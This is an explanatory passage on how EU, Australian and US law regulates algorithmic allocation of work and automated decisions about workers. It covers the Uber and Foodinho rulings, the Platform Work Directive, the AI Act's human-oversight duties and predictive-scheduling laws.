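Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

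Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola tested these terms in Dutch courts. A district court largely sided with the companies in 2021, but on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned much of that result in three judgments.

The appeal court held that Uber's automatic matching of drivers to rides involved automated decisions that significantly affected drivers, since rides determine their income. This didn't make automatic matching illegal. The drivers had asked for information, and because Article 22 applied, they were entitled to a meaningful explanation of the logic behind the decisions. Uber therefore had to explain how it used drivers' data to assign rides and set fares, and Ola had to explain how it used earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores". The companies argued that disclosure would expose trade secrets, but the court didn't accept this as a reason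 to withhold the explanation altogether.

The court also considered drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over alleged fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases. The court found their involvement little more than symbolic, because Uber hadn't shown that they had the knowledge and authority to reach a different decision. Article 22 can therefore still apply to a decision even if the log names a human reviewer. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply fully with the ruling.

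In 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger penalty, fining Uber €824,990,000 for automatically closing drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that suspected fraud or low customer ratings could lead to a temporary closure, and persistently low ratings to a permanent one. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed the fine. The authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed these decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

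Article 22 doesn't specify how thorough a review must be, and 15 seconds for a route could well be too little. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a supplier's recommendation could count as the decision if planners almost always accept it. It is also unclear when an ordinary scheduling decision is significant enough for Article 22 to apply. A year of poor assignments can be, though a single short delivery rarely is. Removing Vera's insulin visit might qualify too, since no person took part in the decision and her health depended on the visit.

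### Foodinho

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has twice applied these rules to Foodinho, which runs the Glovo delivery service in Italy. In 2021 it fined the company €2.6 million. Foodinho scored riders and let those with the best scores choose their shifts first. The Garante found that it hadn't properly explained this system, checked whether the scores were accurate and fair, or given riders a way to reach a human and contest a decision. A Milan court annulled the fine, but Italy's highest court overturned that judgment in 2023.

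The second case began after a rider died in a road accident in Florence in 2022. Foodinho then sent him an automatic message saying it had closed his account for breaking its terms. In November 2024 the Garante fined the company €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 riders. It again objected to the automated decisions about shifts, orders and account closures, and required the company to have trained people who could intervene.

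Both decisions treat access to shifts as important enough to protect by law, but neither settles how much weight a platform may give to punctuality or speed. Foodinho still had serious faults three years after the first fine, so one penalty and a list of corrections weren't enough.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 sets more specific duties. It covers decisions that software "takes or supports", so a platform can't avoid most of these duties by having a person click to approve each decision.

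| Situation | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| Software takes or supports a decision that significantly affects a worker | Explain it on request, and provide a contact person with the authority and training to discuss it |
| The platform restricts, suspends or closes an account | Have a human take the decision, and give written reasons by the day it takes effect |
| A worker asks for a review | Answer in writing within two weeks |
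| A decision has infringed a worker's rights | Correct it within two weeks of the decision or pay compensation, and prevent a repeat |
| The system is in regular use | Evaluate its effects at least every two years, with workers' representatives |

Platforms must employ enough people to oversee their systems. These people need the competence, training and authority to override decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. They are better protected than the operators Elish describes because they have power over the system in addition to formal responsibility for it.

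Platforms must also disclose the main parameters of their systems and the relative importance of each. For a system that minimises travel time plus *w* times lateness, this comes close to requiring the platform to publish *w*, the weight given to lateness. Platforms may not process personal data to predict whether somebody will join a strike. This ban goes further than the Bologna court's ruling against Deliveroo, which concerned a score that fell when riders went on strike.

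Under the directive, only a person may decide to close an account, but software may still assign work. A platform could therefore give a courier so little work that the account is worthless, and courts will have to decide whether this is a decision "of equivalent detriment". The directive's deadlines can also conflict. If a courier complains ten days after a decision, the platform has until day 24 to answer, but on a literal reading the deadline for correcting the decision is day 14.

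The rules on algorithms cover both employees and self-employed people, but only if they work through a digital labour platform, so a warehouse worker whose employer uses the same software isn't covered. Whether the rules cover Amina would depend on how her agency operates. If a platform engaged her through a subcontractor, governments would have to give her the same level of protection as people the platform engages directly.

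Member states had to turn the Platform Work Directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, which draws on a count by the news site EUobserver. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had met parts of the requirements. In August, Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, reported that Czechia expected its main provisions to take effect in January 2027. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted eight countries without a published draft, including Germany and Denmark.

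The delay matters because a worker generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company. Until the other 23 countries pass their laws, couriers there must rely on the GDPR and existing national rules. The EU's Court of Justice can fine late governments, as it did in 2025 when it fined Germany €34 million for delays to a law protecting whistle-blowers. Such fines go to the EU budget rather than to the affected workers.

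### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on *high-risk* systems. Annex III, as reproduced by springlex, includes two relevant uses. The first is software that allocates tasks based on people's behaviour, traits or characteristics, or that monitors and evaluates their performance. The second is software that ranks emergency calls or dispatches police, firefighters or medical help.

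| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Offers shifts first to riders with few absences | Yes | It allocates work by behaviour |
| Decides which emergency gets the next ambulance | Yes | The annex names emergency dispatch |
| Orders a van's stops by distance and deadline | Normally not | It doesn't use the driver's behaviour or traits |
| Gives gas repairs only to licensed technicians | Unclear | A licence may or may not be a personal "characteristic" |

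Many route planners therefore fall outside the high-risk rules. Some fall outside the Act altogether, because it covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which don't bind the courts, exclude some established methods of mathematical optimisation. An optimiser can therefore be exempt from duties that apply to a simple machine-learning model that ranks workers, even if the optimiser's plan is very harmful.

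A route planner can also become high-risk if its use changes. If Amina's agency started using the planner's travel records to rank carers and give the best routes to the fastest, it would be allocating work based on behaviour. Under Article 25, a customer that changes a system's purpose in this way takes on the provider's legal duties, so the agency couldn't simply leave responsibility with the original supplier.

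*Article 14* requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, although the Commission's experiment suggests that a warning alone achieves little.

Article 26 covers the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. It must:

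- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that the data it controls are relevant and representative enough
- watch how the system works, and suspend it and inform the provider if it poses a serious risk
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work

Six months may be too short when someone can file an injury claim years later, so an agency should keep the records of any serious incident longer.

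These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, the Act will require human oversight of algorithmic management from December 2027. The exact date for the uses in Annex III is 2 December 2027.

The Act doesn't define how good oversight has to be. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether overseers catch errors. Amina's planner could pass a checklist because she has an override button and a training certificate, even though she has only 15 seconds for each route. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues more broadly that both laws neglect the quality of human oversight. Planting errors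 to see whether overseers catch them would be a better test than a checklist, and a firm can do this without waiting for a legal standard.

### New South Wales

The Australian state of New South Wales treats scheduling software as a matter of workplace safety. Its parliament passed an amendment in February 2026 that covers any "algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". Businesses must ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that the way such a system allocates work doesn't endanger workers. According to LSJ, a journal for lawyers in the state, the risks businesses must consider include excessive workloads, performance metrics, surveillance and discrimination.

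This approach avoids some of the gaps in European law because it applies whether or not the software is AI, a person approved the plan or the worker uses a platform. The law firm Holding Redlich notes that the business remains responsible even if an "upstream" algorithm allocates the work. An agency whose routes leave carers no time for a break would have to fix them, whoever wrote the software.

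The amendment also lets holders of safety entry permits, usually union officials, require help inspecting a system when they suspect a breach. They must give between 48 hours and 14 days' notice.

The regulator, SafeWork NSW, explains in *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* that only the provisions for preparing inspection guidelines were in force in April 2026, and that the rest would start by proclamation after the guidelines. Holding Redlich, however, reads the law as allowing the main safety duties to start before the guidelines are ready. The law also doesn't define how much work is excessive, so inspectors and courts will have to decide case by case.

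### Predictive scheduling in the United States

American predictive-scheduling laws regulate the schedule itself, so they apply whether a manager or an algorithm wrote it. There is no federal law, but Oregon has had a statewide one since 2018, and San Francisco, Seattle, New York, Chicago, Philadelphia and Los Angeles are among the cities with their own.

Oregon's law covers retail, hotel and restaurant companies with at least 500 employees worldwide. They must publish schedules 14 days ahead. An employer that later moves a shift without cutting its hours generally owes the worker an extra hour's pay. If it cuts the shift, it owes half the pay for the lost hours. Exceptions include changes that workers request and emergencies that stop the business from operating.

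These payments work like a weight that legislators have set in the software's objective. Suppose a shop pays $18 an hour and its software proposes sending a worker home four hours early. The shop would save $72 without the law but only $36 with it, so the software should make the change only if those four hours of work are worth less than $36 to the shop. A planning system that leaves out these payments will recommend changes that cost more than they save.

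Companies that break such laws can face large penalties. In December 2025, Starbucks agreed to pay about $38.9 million to settle New York City's claims that it had broken the city's scheduling rules.

But a schedule given two weeks in advance can still be unfair. These laws generally don't require an employer to explain why one worker always gets the late shifts, or to have anyone review the schedules the software produces. Their coverage is also narrow, although Chicago's extends to healthcare and warehouses.

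### Employers' objections

None of these laws requires a person to approve every assignment, so human review is possible at the speed of modern dispatch, despite the common objection that it isn't. If a platform's 10,000 couriers each receive 20 orders a day and contest one assignment in 1,000, the platform has 200 reviews to do a day. At 15 minutes each, they take 50 hours, or just over seven people working seven-hour days. The objection would be stronger if couriers requested explanations for thousands of trivial decisions, and the directive gives platforms no clear way to refuse such requests.

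Account closures are much rarer, but a mistaken one does much more harm. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of that group were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey can't establish the error rate for all closures, but it is good reason for a platform to check before taking away somebody's income.

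Companies also worry that disclosure will reveal trade secrets or help workers cheat. The Platform Work Directive requires them to disclose the main parameters and their relative importance, but not the source code, and courts that order further disclosure must be able to protect confidential material. Couriers who respond to the published rules by working when customers need them are doing what the company wants. If they can raise their scores without improving the service, the score is a bad measure. Secrecy is easier to defend for fraud checks, because a dishonest driver who knows the exact threshold can keep thefts below it to avoid detection.

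In New South Wales, business groups opposed giving union officials access to digital systems. Officials must suspect a breach and give notice, which partly addresses this concern, and the regulator's guidelines should also help. But the definition of a digital work system is wide enough to cover a spreadsheet that fills in a rota. The duty is limited to what is "reasonably practicable", which should keep it small for the owner of such a spreadsheet, though a small employer may still have to pay for legal advice to be sure.

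Employers should answer for a supplier's model even if they don't understand it, because they chose the software, decide how much authority to give it and can switch it off. If managers can't explain how a system assigns work, they should give it less authority until they can. Their lack of understanding is a good reason to put direct duties on suppliers as well, but it doesn't justify leaving the risk with Amina, who understands the model no better and can't switch it off.

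A right to human review will help workers only if the reviewer can find out why the system made its decision and has the authority to change it. Some managers doubt that the right changes anything. Pannini and Benassi studied British call centres where software scores employees' conversations. Union representatives said these scores could affect variable pay by up to 40%. Feelings about the software were less negative where workers could challenge a score and a manager could correct it. The study doesn't show that the corrected scores were more accurate, and many managers seemed to have only a limited understanding of the software.
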